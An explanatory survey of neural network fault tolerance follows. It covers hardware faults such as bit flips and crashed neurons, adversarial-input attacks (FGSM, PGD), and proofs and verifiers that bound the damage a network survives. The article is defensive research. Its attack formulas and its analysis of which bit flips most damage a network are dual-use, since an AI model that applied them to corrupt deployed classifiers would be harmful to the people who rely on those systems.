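# Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks under Adversarial Conditions

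## What faults, adversarial inputs and redundancy are

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers adjusted by training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its fault tolerance is how well its output stays within a stated limit when some of those numbers, or some of the arithmetic, are wrong. Engineers who put networks into cars or spacecraft care about this because chips wear out and radiation disturbs memory. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023, since updated) reviews 220 articles about such hardware faults, dated January 2019 to March 2024. Adversarial conditions differ from these accidental faults because somebody chooses the damage or the input to make the network err.

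### Neurons, scores and the margin

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Neurons stand in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In the notation of Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, layer *l* computes

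a_l = W_l · a_(l−1) + b_l

where W_l holds the layer's weights, b_l its biases and a_(l−1) the values from the layer before; the activation function then acts on the result. After training, the network uses the same weights for every input, so a damaged weight can go on doing harm until somebody restores it.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the network chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second-highest. Suppose a road-sign classifier's top two scores are 7.2 for "stop" and 5.9 for "speed limit", a margin of 1.3. A disturbance that changes each score by at most 0.6 can reduce the margin by at most 1.2, so the decision stays the same. If each score can change by 0.7, the margin can shrink by 1.4, and the decision may change.

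### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is a defect in the network's stored values or computation. It may cause an error, which is a wrong intermediate value, and the error may cause a failure, which is a wrong final output. Much of the apparent robustness of neural networks comes from errors that disappear before they reach the output.

Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out when a neuron masks an error in this way. The analysis uses an S-shaped activation function that flattens out near −1 and +1. If a neuron's weighted sum should be 6, its correct output is about 0.995, and an error that lowers the sum to 5 still gives about 0.987. If the sum should be 0, where the curve is steep, an error of the same size changes the output by about 0.46. Many later networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into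 zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so a large positive error passes through to the output.

An error that changes a classifier's scores does not cause a failure if the margin is large enough to keep the same class on top. A network that outputs a quantity, such as the voltage for a motor, has no such margin. Any error that reaches its output changes that quantity, which counts as a failure if the change exceeds the stated limit.

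A stuck-at-zero fault fixes a weight or a neuron's output at zero, and a neuron whose output is stuck this way has crashed. Parts can also stick at other values, which Clay and Sequin (1991) pointed out in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs* can be much worse. If the output of a hidden neuron (one between input and output) sticks at one of the chip's power-supply voltages, the network loses the neuron's true signal and gains a large false one. A bit flip changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In a Byzantine fault, a term from distributed computing, the faulty part sends arbitrary values, and the analyst has to assume the worst ones. The analyst must also cap those values, since otherwise a single neuron could push the output anywhere.

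Faults also differ in how long they last. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) separates transient faults, which do not recur, from intermittent faults, which do, usually at irregular intervals. A permanent fault stays until somebody repairs or replaces the part. A fault's effect can outlast its cause. A particle strike is over in an instant, but a bit that it flips in memory stays wrong until the computer writes to that cell again. One fault can also cause many errors. Chips that run neural networks use the same arithmetic unit for many neurons in several layers, so, as Duddu and colleagues note, a single broken unit can put zeros in many places at once.

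### What one flipped bit does

The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit flips and how the hardware stores numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two) and 23 give the fraction. The format stores exponents with 127 added, so 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, has the exponent bits 01111110, or 126. Flipping the top exponent bit changes them to 11111110, or 254, which stands for 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit instead changes 0.5 by only about 0.00000006. Trained weights are mostly small, and every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit typically makes a weight enormous.

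A single bit flip can change an eight-bit integer by at most 128. In two's complement, the usual way to write signed integers, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64 down to 1. Flipping the top bit of 3 (00000011) gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3, or −125. Programs that store weights this way multiply the integer by a scale factor, so with a factor of 0.01 the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25. That can still badly distort a sum in which the other weights are around 0.03, but it cannot make the other terms negligible as 10³⁸ does. A report that a network "survived a hundred bit flips" therefore means little without the number format and the positions of the bits. Positions matter even more when an attacker injects the faults, for instance by disturbing the supply voltage, and can choose where they land.

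### Adversarial inputs and adversarial training

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make an intact network err. A common choice is the L-infinity limit, under which no single number in the input may change by more than ε. In a picture, the attacker may make every pixel slightly lighter or darker at once.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum to explain why such a small change can matter. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, every change increases the sum. The total increase is ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, so it grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only ε. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and for weights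 of equal size their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. On a digit image of 784 pixels, the attacker's change therefore has 28 times the typical effect of a random one.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) carries this over to a whole network. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network with weights θ is on input x with correct label y. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises, and FGSM takes one full-sized step in all those directions:

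x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a network of a type in use at the time misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a larger version on a mix of FGSM and clean inputs, an early form of adversarial training, and its error on FGSM inputs fell to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The same gap between random and chosen disturbances appears with faults.

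The 17.9% holds only for FGSM, though. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stressed that its inventors built FGSM for speed and not to find the best possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower and stronger. It takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves any pixel that has strayed past the limit back to it:

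xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Π is the move back within the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses for each image were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

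Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard form, as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the worst allowed change δ to a given input. The outer minimum is the trainer's task of finding weights that keep the loss under that worst change low on average over the data (the E). If the loss were close to zero for every allowed change, no permitted attack could succeed. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so in practice this assurance depends on how well PGD finds the worst case. The best networks of 2017 kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, and 46% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. They also needed much more capacity than networks that only had to classify clean images.

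An adaptive attack is one that the attacker computes against the system with its faults and defences in place. A test that reuses attacks from before the defence existed can make the defence look better than it is.

### Spare neurons, copies and versions

Redundancy is capacity beyond what the task needs. The form that takes the fewest extra resources is spare neurons within one network. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka, in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, observed that networks often contain more units than the minimum, but the extra units help only if they share the work. An engineer can make them share it by splitting a hidden neuron into four, each with a quarter of the original outgoing weight. If one of the four crashes, the network loses a quarter of the original neuron's contribution instead of all of it. *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets* (1995) replicates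 hidden neurons in this way and derives a lower bound on the replication needed to tolerate any single fault.

Surplus neurons can also make a network look more fault tolerant without changing the neurons it relies on. Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, noted that parameters which contribute nothing improve a network's average score in a fault test, because many random faults then hit something useless.

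The traditional engineering approach to redundancy is to run several identical copies of the whole system and take the majority output. With five copies, the result is right as long as three work. Duddu and colleagues consider this infeasible where computing power is scarce. Differently built versions require at least as many resources, but the reason to use them is common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail for one shared reason. For example, three identical copies given the same adversarial input all compute the same wrong answer, so voting does not correct the error. *Fault tolerance to detect undesirable neural network behavior* (Lussier, Schon and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes "diversified redundancy" between networks to detect situations unlike those in the training data. However, building the versions differently does not make their failures independent. Goodfellow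 and colleagues had already reported that one adversarial input often fools models with different architectures or different training data.

### The belief in inherent fault tolerance

The idea that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant came from the brain. People lose neurons all their lives without noticeably losing the ability to walk or understand speech, and artificial networks are loose imitations of biological ones. Distributed processing seemed to explain this tolerance, since losing a few neurons should hardly matter when many contribute to each answer. Segee quotes a 1991 text by Nelson that called neural networks "extremely fault tolerant" and claimed that some percentage of the nodes could stop working without much change in overall behaviour.

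Some experiments did suggest this. In reviewing the early literature, Kulakov and colleagues cite Tai's finding that a Hopfield network, which recalls stored patterns from partial ones, tolerated losses of up to 40%. They also cite Moore, who argued instead that neural computers would need high-quality parts because they have so many components, and Nijhuis, who concluded that fault tolerance depends on a suitable training scheme.

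Segee called the belief "simply not true". The test network had one input, one output and a hundred hidden neurons, and it learned the sine function from thirty points. Losing a single weight could ruin the result. The work was not spread evenly across the many neurons, because training leaves its division to chance. A few neurons may do most of the computation, or two may produce large values of opposite sign that nearly cancel. If one contributes +50 and the other −49.9, the pair adds only 0.1 to the output, but if either fails, the output shifts by about 50.

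Segee also saw that the answer depends on which faults the tester picks. An average over random faults describes typical damage, while the single most damaging fault gives a worst case. The worst case becomes impractical to find as the number of faults grows, since a network with only fifty weights can lose seven of them in almost 100 million ways. Segee therefore removed the most damaging weight, then the most damaging of those that remained, and so on. This shortcut can miss a group of weights whose combined loss is ruinous even though losing any one of them is harmless.

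The dissertation also found that radial basis function networks, whose neurons each respond to one region of the input, held up much better. After such a network was trained with random intermittent faults, losing any single weight left its output unchanged or even improved it. Bolt's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks* (1992), had the question of inherent tolerance as its subtitle. Nine years later, Piuri still found it necessary to argue that neural networks are not intrinsically fault tolerant, and showed in simulations that single errors had a real effect and that retraining around a fault did not fully remove that effect.

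These results show that neural networks are not inherently fault tolerant. They are weaker evidence about large classifiers, because Segee's sine network had no margin to absorb an error and was tiny by later standards.

### An adversarial input as a fault in the input

In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) proposed treating an adversarial input as an external fault, alongside internal faults such as dead neurons. They wanted a curve showing how performance declines as the disturbance grows, rather than a single error rate at one fixed disturbance size ε.

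Their measure was mutual information, the number of bits by which the network's answer reduces uncertainty about the true label. They tested it on two versions of a small four-layer network that read house numbers from photographs. The version trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was slightly less accurate on clean images (90% against 94%). Under an attack that pushed each digit towards the next one, it lost at most about 0.50 bits, compared with about 0.75 for the other version, and its decline was more gradual. Two small networks are weak evidence for weight decay as a defence. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell to zero while mutual information rose to its maximum, because the network consistently read each digit as the next one. Galloway and colleagues interpret this as success, since by then the picture really had turned into the next digit. But mutual information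 alone is not enough to show this, because a network that called every clear 3 a 4, every clear 4 a 5, and so on through the digits would score just as well.

Faults and adversarial inputs are alike in some ways. Piuri's list of possible errors includes an unexpected value at a neuron's input, and the network processes that value in the same way whether a faulty neuron or outside noise caused it. Masking and margins also work the same way for both, and an average over random disturbances can hide a very bad worst case in either.

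Three years before Galloway, however, Kulakov and colleagues had called it a "common misunderstanding" to confuse fault tolerance with robustness to noisy inputs, and there are practical reasons to agree with them. An adversarial input doesn't break anything in the machine, so running the calculation again on a second chip gives the same wrong answer, whereas this check would expose many hardware faults. Reloading the weights repairs a flipped bit but doesn't correct a doctored picture. The disturbances also differ in size and extent. An L-infinity attack makes tiny changes to a great many values, while a fault may change one value by 38 orders of magnitude and then affect every input that follows. Finally, somebody has to compute an adversarial input, whereas a fault can occur without anyone causing it.

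*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) treats adversarial inputs and injected faults as separate threats that require different kinds of access to the system. A fault can still make an adversarial attack easier. In the road-sign example, a fault that narrows the margin from 1.3 to 0.4 causes no failure by itself, and a test on clean images would not reveal it, but an attacker who alters the image then has less than a third of the original margin to overcome.

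## Proofs of how much damage a network can survive

When an adversary chooses the faults, testing cannot show how many a network survives, because there are too many cases to try. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, give the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to pick the 50, and a complete test would have to run each of them on every possible input. A proof replaces these tests with a calculation from the network's weights. The result covers every choice of neurons and every input, but it holds only under the proof's assumptions, and the network can often survive many more faults than the proof guarantees.

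### Crashes in a single hidden layer

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, start with a network that has one hidden layer and outputs a quantity between 0 and 1. Each of its N hidden neurons sends a value y_i between 0 and 1, and the output is the weighted sum

F_neu(x) = w_1·y_1(x) + … + w_N·y_N(x)

The network approximates a target function F with an error of at most ε′ on every input. The user can accept a larger error, ε. The question is how many neurons can crash before the error exceeds ε.

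The gap between ε′ and ε comes from over-provisioning, or building the network with more neurons than accuracy ε requires. A network with the smallest number of neurons that can reach ε cannot tolerate a single crash, because otherwise removing the crashed neuron would give a smaller network that still reached ε. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui cite a result by Barron that the achievable error of a large network shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. By that rule, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.04 takes about two and a half times as many neurons.

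Now suppose that N_fail neurons crash and send zero. The output loses their terms, so it shifts by

|F_neu(x) − F_fail(x)| = |Σ w_i·y_i(x)| ≤ Σ |w_i| ≤ N_fail · w_m

where the sums run over the crashed neurons and w_m is the largest output weight in absolute value. The first inequality holds because no y_i is greater than 1, and the second because no weight is greater than w_m. The damaged network's error is at most the original error plus this shift, or ε′ + N_fail·w_m. It therefore stays within ε if

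N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

With ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.04, damage can add at most 0.06 to the error. A network of 100 neurons with output weights of 0.01 therefore tolerates 0.06/0.01 = 6 crashes, whichever six neurons fail. If one of the 100 weights is 0.2 instead, the formula gives 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, which rounds down to a guarantee of 0 crashes. Losing that one neuron while it sends 1 shifts the output by 0.2, more than three times the 0.06 allowed. The network can still lose any six of the other 99 neurons, but the guarantee has to cover every choice of neurons, including the one with the large weight.

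The last step of the proof can undercount the crashes a network survives, because it treats every crashed neuron as if it had the largest weight. Adding up the actual weights, starting with the largest, gives a better count. With one weight of 0.03 and 99 of 0.01, the formula allows two crashes, counted as 0.03 each for a total of 0.06. The four largest weights also add up to 0.06, so the network tolerates any four crashes.

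El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also prove that their bound is tight, meaning that nobody can improve it without knowing more about the network. In their worst case, the crashed neurons are the ones with the largest weights, all of the same sign. The input makes these neurons all send values close to 1, and the intact network's output for it is already wrong by almost ε′ in the direction that the crashes push it. In the example with equal weights, a seventh crash then brings the error close to 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11. The proof assumes that such an input exists, and a network without one may survive many more crashes than the formula allows. Random crashes on ordinary inputs would seldom produce the worst case, but an adversary who controls both the faults and the input would look for it.

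Nobody can compute ε′ exactly, because the training data give the target function's value at only some inputs. For a classifier, the margin can replace it. A crash changes the gap between two class scores by at most the difference between the crashed neuron's weights to those two classes. Suppose no such difference exceeds 0.1 in the road-sign classifier, which had a margin of 1.3 between "stop" and "speed limit" on one picture. Twelve crashes can then reduce the gap by at most 1.2, so "stop" still scores higher. This count applies only to that picture, and a less clear one would allow fewer crashes.

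El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault concede that worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic for random crashes, and they use the average weight instead of the largest. In the network with one weight of 0.2 and 99 of 0.01, the average is 0.0119, so five random crashes shift the output by at most 0.06 on average. The worst-case bound doesn't guarantee that the same network survives even one crash. The results differ because five random crashes include the heavy neuron only one time in twenty, while an adversary would always include it.

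### Neurons that send wrong values

A crashed neuron only goes silent, but a single Byzantine neuron can make any network fail if the values it sends are unbounded. Suppose the faulty neuron is in the last hidden layer, has a nonzero output weight w, and sends v instead of y. The output then shifts by w·(v − y). If the network was within ε of the target, any shift of more than 2ε takes it outside that range, so an error of 3ε/w in the neuron's value is enough. With ε = 0.1 and w = 0.01, that error is 30. Spare neurons do not help, because the other neurons in the layer still send their usual values and nothing cancels the error.

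El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that each connection has a limited capacity C, like a physical wire. They define C as the largest value that a faulty neuron can transmit, but their formula requires C to be the largest difference between the transmitted value and the correct one. A neuron that sends −C instead of 1 is wrong by C + 1. If a neuron with outputs between 0 and 1 crashes, the largest difference is 1. Number formats also limit the error, though the limit is sometimes too large to be useful. An eight-bit value can be wrong by at most 255 steps of its scale, but a flipped exponent bit in a 32-bit floating-point value can cause an almost unlimited error.

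With two hidden layers, an error in the first layer passes through the second before it reaches the output. How much of it gets through depends on K, the steepest slope of the activation function (its Lipschitz constant). For the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use, K is 1/4. Let f₁ and f₂ be the numbers of faulty neurons in the two layers, N₂ the width of the second layer, w₂ the largest weight between the layers and w₃ the largest output weight.

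The f₁ faulty neurons change the weighted sum of each second-layer neuron by at most f₁·w₂·C. The activation function turns that into a change of at most K·f₁·w₂·C in the neuron's output. There are N₂ − f₂ correct neurons in the second layer that pass on such an error, each with an output weight of at most w₃. The f₂ faulty neurons in the second layer add at most f₂·w₃·C directly. The total is what El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the forward error propagation:

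Fep = C · [ f₂·w₃ + f₁·w₂·K·(N₂ − f₂)·w₃ ]

The network tolerates the faults if Fep is at most ε − ε′. For example, suppose a sigmoid network has 100 neurons in its second layer, with w₂ = 0.1 and w₃ = 0.01. If two neurons crash in the first layer and one in the second (C = 1 for crashes), Fep is 0.0495 + 0.01 = 0.0595, just under the earlier limit of 0.06.

Doubling the width of the second layer without changing the weights worsens the bound, raising it to about 0.11, because twice as many neurons now pass on the first layer's errors. If w₃ also falls to 0.005, so that each neuron contributes half as much, the bound is about 0.055, a small improvement. The width of the first layer does not appear in the formula, so doubling it helps only if the weights leaving it shrink. With w₂ = 0.05, the bound falls to about 0.035.

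A corollary in *When Neurons Fail* states that for any pattern of faults and any accuracy, there is a network that tolerates those faults at that accuracy. The proof makes the layers "large enough" without shrinking the weights, so Fep grows instead of falling. Splitting every neuron into r copies, each with 1/r of its outgoing weight, as in the previous section, repairs the proof. Both w₂ and w₃ shrink by a factor of r while N₂ grows by the same factor, so Fep falls to roughly 1/r of its old value. This holds only for a fixed number of faults. If each neuron's chance of failing stays the same, a network with r times as many neurons has about r times as many faults, and the gain in the bound disappears.

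The bound grows quickly with depth because each further layer can multiply an error by up to K·N·w. This factor is 2.5 for a sigmoid layer with 100 neurons and weights of up to 0.1, and about 9,500 over ten such layers. Real errors would rarely grow this much, since the calculation assumes that every weight has the maximum size and that no errors cancel. Flatter activation functions and smaller weights both lower the bound, but El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that such a network may need more neurons, and that a flatter function may also make training slower.

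The same reasoning covers other defects. A fault in one connection changes the input sum of the receiving neuron, and the activation function limits the resulting change in that neuron's output to at most K times the change in the sum. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also use this reasoning to bound the effect of rounding every neuron's output, which happens when engineers choose a shorter number format to save memory.

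### Random crashes

When hardware wears out, neurons fail regardless of how important they are. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) therefore assume that every neuron in a layer crashes independently with the same small probability p. They study the mean and spread of Δ, the damaged network's output minus the intact network's output.

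They first prove that computing the average of Δ, or of any of its powers, is NP-hard, even approximately. This means that a fast method for all networks would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof uses one of these problems: given a list of whole numbers, does some non-empty selection of them add up to zero? The numbers become the inputs of a small network. Two neurons check whether the sum of the inputs is at least zero and at most zero, and another outputs 1 only if both conditions hold. A crashed input drops out of the sum. If the full list does not add up to zero, the intact network outputs 0, and the average error tells whether any selection of surviving inputs does add up to zero. (When all the inputs crash the sum is also zero, which the printed proof overlooks, but the probability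 of that case is easy to calculate and subtract.)

Despite this result, the average error can still be estimated for many networks. The proof rules out approximate answers by multiplying the output by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so that a single very unlikely crash pattern still affects the average. Many networks have outputs that stay between 0 and 1, and for these, simulating 10,000 random crash patterns typically gives the average error on one input to within about 0.02. However, sampling will probably miss the rare and very damaging patterns that an adversary wants.

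El-Mhamdi and colleagues use two tiny networks to show what makes random crashes harmless or harmful. Both have n inputs, all equal to 1, and each input crashes with probability p. One network averages the inputs, y = Σx_i/n, and the other uses only the first, y = x_1. Both output 1 when no input crashes. The paper gives their mean errors opposite signs, but the signs should be the same, because a crash can only lower either output. The calculation is short enough to redo.

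Let ξ_i be 1 if input i crashes and 0 otherwise. Then ξ_i has mean p and variance p(1 − p). For the averaging network, Δ = −(ξ_1 + … + ξ_n)/n, which has mean −p. Because the crashes are independent, the variances of the ξ_i add, so the variance of Δ is n·p(1 − p)/n², or about p/n. For the network that uses only x_1, Δ = −ξ_1, which also has mean −p, but its variance is p(1 − p), or about p.

With n = 100 and p = 0.001, both networks lose 0.001 on average. The averaging network has no crashes about 90% of the time and otherwise usually loses 0.01. The network that depends on x_1 is unharmed 99.9% of the time and loses its whole output the remaining 0.1%. Judged by average error, the two are equally fault tolerant, but an adversary who can cause one crash can make the second network lose its whole output and the averaging network only 0.01.

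For larger networks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate the effect g_i of each neuron's crash from the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron. Their main theorem then gives

mean of Δ ≈ p · Σ g_i

variance of Δ ≈ p · Σ g_i²

plus remainders that are small under the paper's assumptions. In the averaging network every g_i is −1/n, and in the other network g_1 is −1 and the rest are zero, which gives the values above. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, evaluating these formulas takes about as long as running the network once.

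By Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only a quantity's mean and variance, the probability that the quantity is at least t away from its mean is at most the variance divided by t². For the averaging network with n = 100 and p = 0.001, a loss of 0.05 or more is at least 0.049 away from the mean, so its probability is at most 0.42%. This guarantee is very loose, because the true probability of such a loss, which requires five or more of the 100 inputs to crash, is less than one in ten million. El-Mhamdi and colleagues strengthen the guarantee by running several copies of the network and taking the median output, which requires the copies to fail independently.

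The formulas also show how to distribute a fixed number of neurons among layers. Each layer contributes variance proportional to p divided by its width, so one very narrow layer can spoil the fault tolerance of an otherwise wide network. Widening the layers does not shrink the mean, which in the averaging network remains −p regardless of the number of inputs.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The crash probability must be small, at most about one in a thousand. Each layer must have at least about a hundred neurons. Neighbouring neurons must also compute similar things, so that widening a layer produces a finer version of the same network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this third assumption the continuous limit, and much of the result depends on it. It excludes networks like y = x_1, where only one neuron matters, so it assumes part of the even sharing that people took for granted when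 they believed networks were inherently fault tolerant. They add terms to the training objective that push a network towards the continuous limit. The method also needs smooth activation functions, and they note that their approximation fails for ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

### Faults and adversarial inputs together

In the proofs so far, the faults change and the input is whatever it is. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, let an attacker change both the weights and the input, each within a limit. Take one neuron with weights w_i and inputs a_i. If the weights change by u_i and the inputs by v_i, its sum changes by

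Σ(w_i + u_i)(a_i + v_i) − Σ w_i·a_i = Σ u_i·a_i + Σ w_i·v_i + Σ u_i·v_i

Here Σ u_i·a_i is the effect of the faults alone, and Σ w_i·v_i is the effect of the altered input alone. The cross term, Σ u_i·v_i, appears only when the faults and the altered input occur together.

Suppose that a neuron computes the score of a rival class from 100 inputs of 0.5, each with a weight of 0.1. The score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.0. It rises to 6.0 if every input grows by 0.1, or if every weight grows by 0.02. With both changes it is 100 × 0.12 × 0.6 = 7.2, which is 0.2 more than adding the two separate increases would give. If the score of the chosen class stays at 7.1, the network survives either change alone but fails under both.

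The cross term can also reduce the combined effect. If every input shrinks by 0.1 and every weight by 0.02, the score falls to 100 × 0.08 × 0.4 = 3.2. This drop of 1.8 is smaller than the sum of the two separate drops, 2.0. The combined harm exceeds the sum in the worst case, when an attacker chooses changes whose products push the score in the wrong direction.

The extra 0.2 is fairly small because inputs and weights each grew by only 20%, which makes the cross term 20% of 20%, or 4% of the original score. The cross term matters most when a fault has no effect by itself. If a fault raises the weight on a black pixel, whose value is 0, from 0.1 to 50, the product is still zero and the network's answer for that picture doesn't change. But if an attacker then brightens the pixel by 0.1, the damaged weight adds 5 to the sum, while the original weight would have added 0.01.

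To extend the calculation to a whole network, Tsai and colleagues follow the errors from layer to layer. Let every weight in layer N change by at most ε_N and every input value by at most ε_x. For each layer, let ‖W‖ be the largest total of absolute weights going into any one of its neurons. If no value entering a layer is wrong by more than e, no value leaving it is wrong by more than ‖W‖·e, provided that the activation function's slope is at most 1. The altered input therefore reaches layer N as an error of at most

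e = ε_x · ‖W¹‖ · … · ‖W^(N−1)‖

In layer N, the weight changes come in as well. Let A be the sum of the absolute values that enter this layer in the intact network, and d_N their number. The error that leaves the layer is at most

η = ε_N·A + (‖W^N‖ + d_N·ε_N)·e

The cross term is d_N·ε_N·e. With the numbers from the single neuron, η is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2, the same 2.2 by which its score rose. Each hidden layer after N multiplies η by its own ‖W‖. The output layer multiplies the result by D, the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights:

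change in the gap between two classes ≤ D · ‖W^(L−1)‖ · … · ‖W^(N+1)‖ · η

If this bound is smaller than the gap between the chosen class's score and every rival's, no permitted combination of faults and input changes alters the decision. When every layer can have faults, ‖W‖ + d·ε replaces ‖W‖ in each hidden layer that the input error passes through. If this raises the factor from 10 to 12 in each of three layers, the error can grow by a factor of 1,728 instead of 1,000. Each layer's own weight changes also add terms to the bound. Tsai and colleagues also turned the bound into a training penalty and tested the resulting networks under joint attacks.

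The calculation is simpler when only the weights change. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) treats this case with a separate limit for each layer. Changes of up to ε in the output layer's weights move the gap between two classes by at most 2ε times the sum of the values entering that layer. The factor is 2 because the worst faults both raise the rival class's weights and lower the chosen class's. If the entering values add up to 50, the road-sign classifier, with its margin of 1.3, is safe as long as every output weight changes by less than 0.013.

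Limits of this kind work well for small errors that affect many weights, such as rounding, but are poorly suited to bit flips. In the previous section, a single flip changed an eight-bit weight from 0.03 to −1.25. Covering that flip would require ε = 1.28, but the bound would then allow every weight in the layer to change by that much at once, and hardly any network would pass such a test.

### Real hardware and newer networks

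All these proofs require stating in advance how many faults there can be or how large they are. The crash bound for one hidden layer covers every possible set of N_fail neurons, so it holds even if the neurons do not fail independently. But on a chip where one arithmetic unit serves many neurons, a single defect can easily cause more than six crashes. The results for random crashes assume independence. If all the inputs of the averaging network crash together or not at all, the variance of its error is about p instead of p/n, which is no better than for the network that depends on x_1.

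The crash bound is also harder to apply to ReLU networks, because it relies on a sigmoid neuron never sending more than 1, and ReLU's output has no upper limit. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault replace the 1 with the largest value that the neurons of a layer can reach, which has to be calculated for each network. A maximum measured on test data is not enough against an adversary, who may find an input that produces a larger value.

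Bounds that multiply one number per layer are also loose. Each ‖W‖ measures how much a layer amplifies the most harmful pattern of errors, but the previous layer seldom produces exactly that pattern. The overestimate compounds from layer to layer, so the bound may fail to certify a deep network that is safe.

Checking one particular network avoids much of this looseness. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that store each weight as an integer of four to eight bits. It illustrates the attack with a small four-bit network whose two output scores for one input are 0 and −0.14. One of the network's weights is −1, stored as 1111 in binary. Flipping a single bit can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. Only the change to 7 switches the decision from the first class to the second, by raising the second score to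 1.

Their program, BFAVerifier, checks such flips for a whole region of inputs at once, so it covers both faults and adversarial inputs. It replaces the attacked weight with intervals that contain every value the flips can produce, then computes a range that must contain every possible output. If no output in that range is wrong, the network is safe. If the range is too wide to tell, the program turns the question into an optimisation problem that a standard solver can answer exactly, given enough time. Zhang and colleagues tested it on digit-reading and aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, and proved most of the undamaged networks in their benchmark safe from the flips they considered. By default, the program assumes that the attacker can damage only one weight or bias. Larger attacks quickly become harder to check, because a network with 100,000 eight-bit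 parameters has 800,000 possible single flips but about 3.2 × 10¹¹ possible pairs.

Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* why faults in the parameters are harder to analyse than changes to the input. When only the input varies, the weights are known constants, and linear equations and inequalities can describe a ReLU network. When the weights vary too, the description contains products of two unknowns, a weight and the value it multiplies, which is the same kind of product that creates the cross term.

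Wurm proves that checking a network then becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That is at least as hard as the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some selection of numbers adds up to zero, and probably harder. The result holds even for networks without any activation function, which are easy to check when only the input varies, and even if each parameter can move only within a narrow range. The theorem assumes that parameters can take any real value in their range, so it does not directly apply to BFAVerifier's integers, which can take only finitely many values.

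Neither result gives a practical guarantee for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention step multiplies values computed from the input by one another, so no fixed slope K limits how much the step amplifies an error unless those values are bounded.

Two recent theorems cover transformers whose parameters have changed. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) bounds the difference between the outputs of an original and a perturbed transformer, taking the attention step into account. The bound is meant to explain how well transformers handle new data, and it assumes random changes of limited typical size across the parameters, whereas a bit flip can change one parameter enormously. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, after random changes to the parameters,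 a long binary input is likely to have some positions where flipping the input bit hardly affects the output. This result compares two outputs of the same perturbed network, so those outputs may still be far from the original network's. It also shows only that some positions are likely to be safe, and an attacker could choose others.

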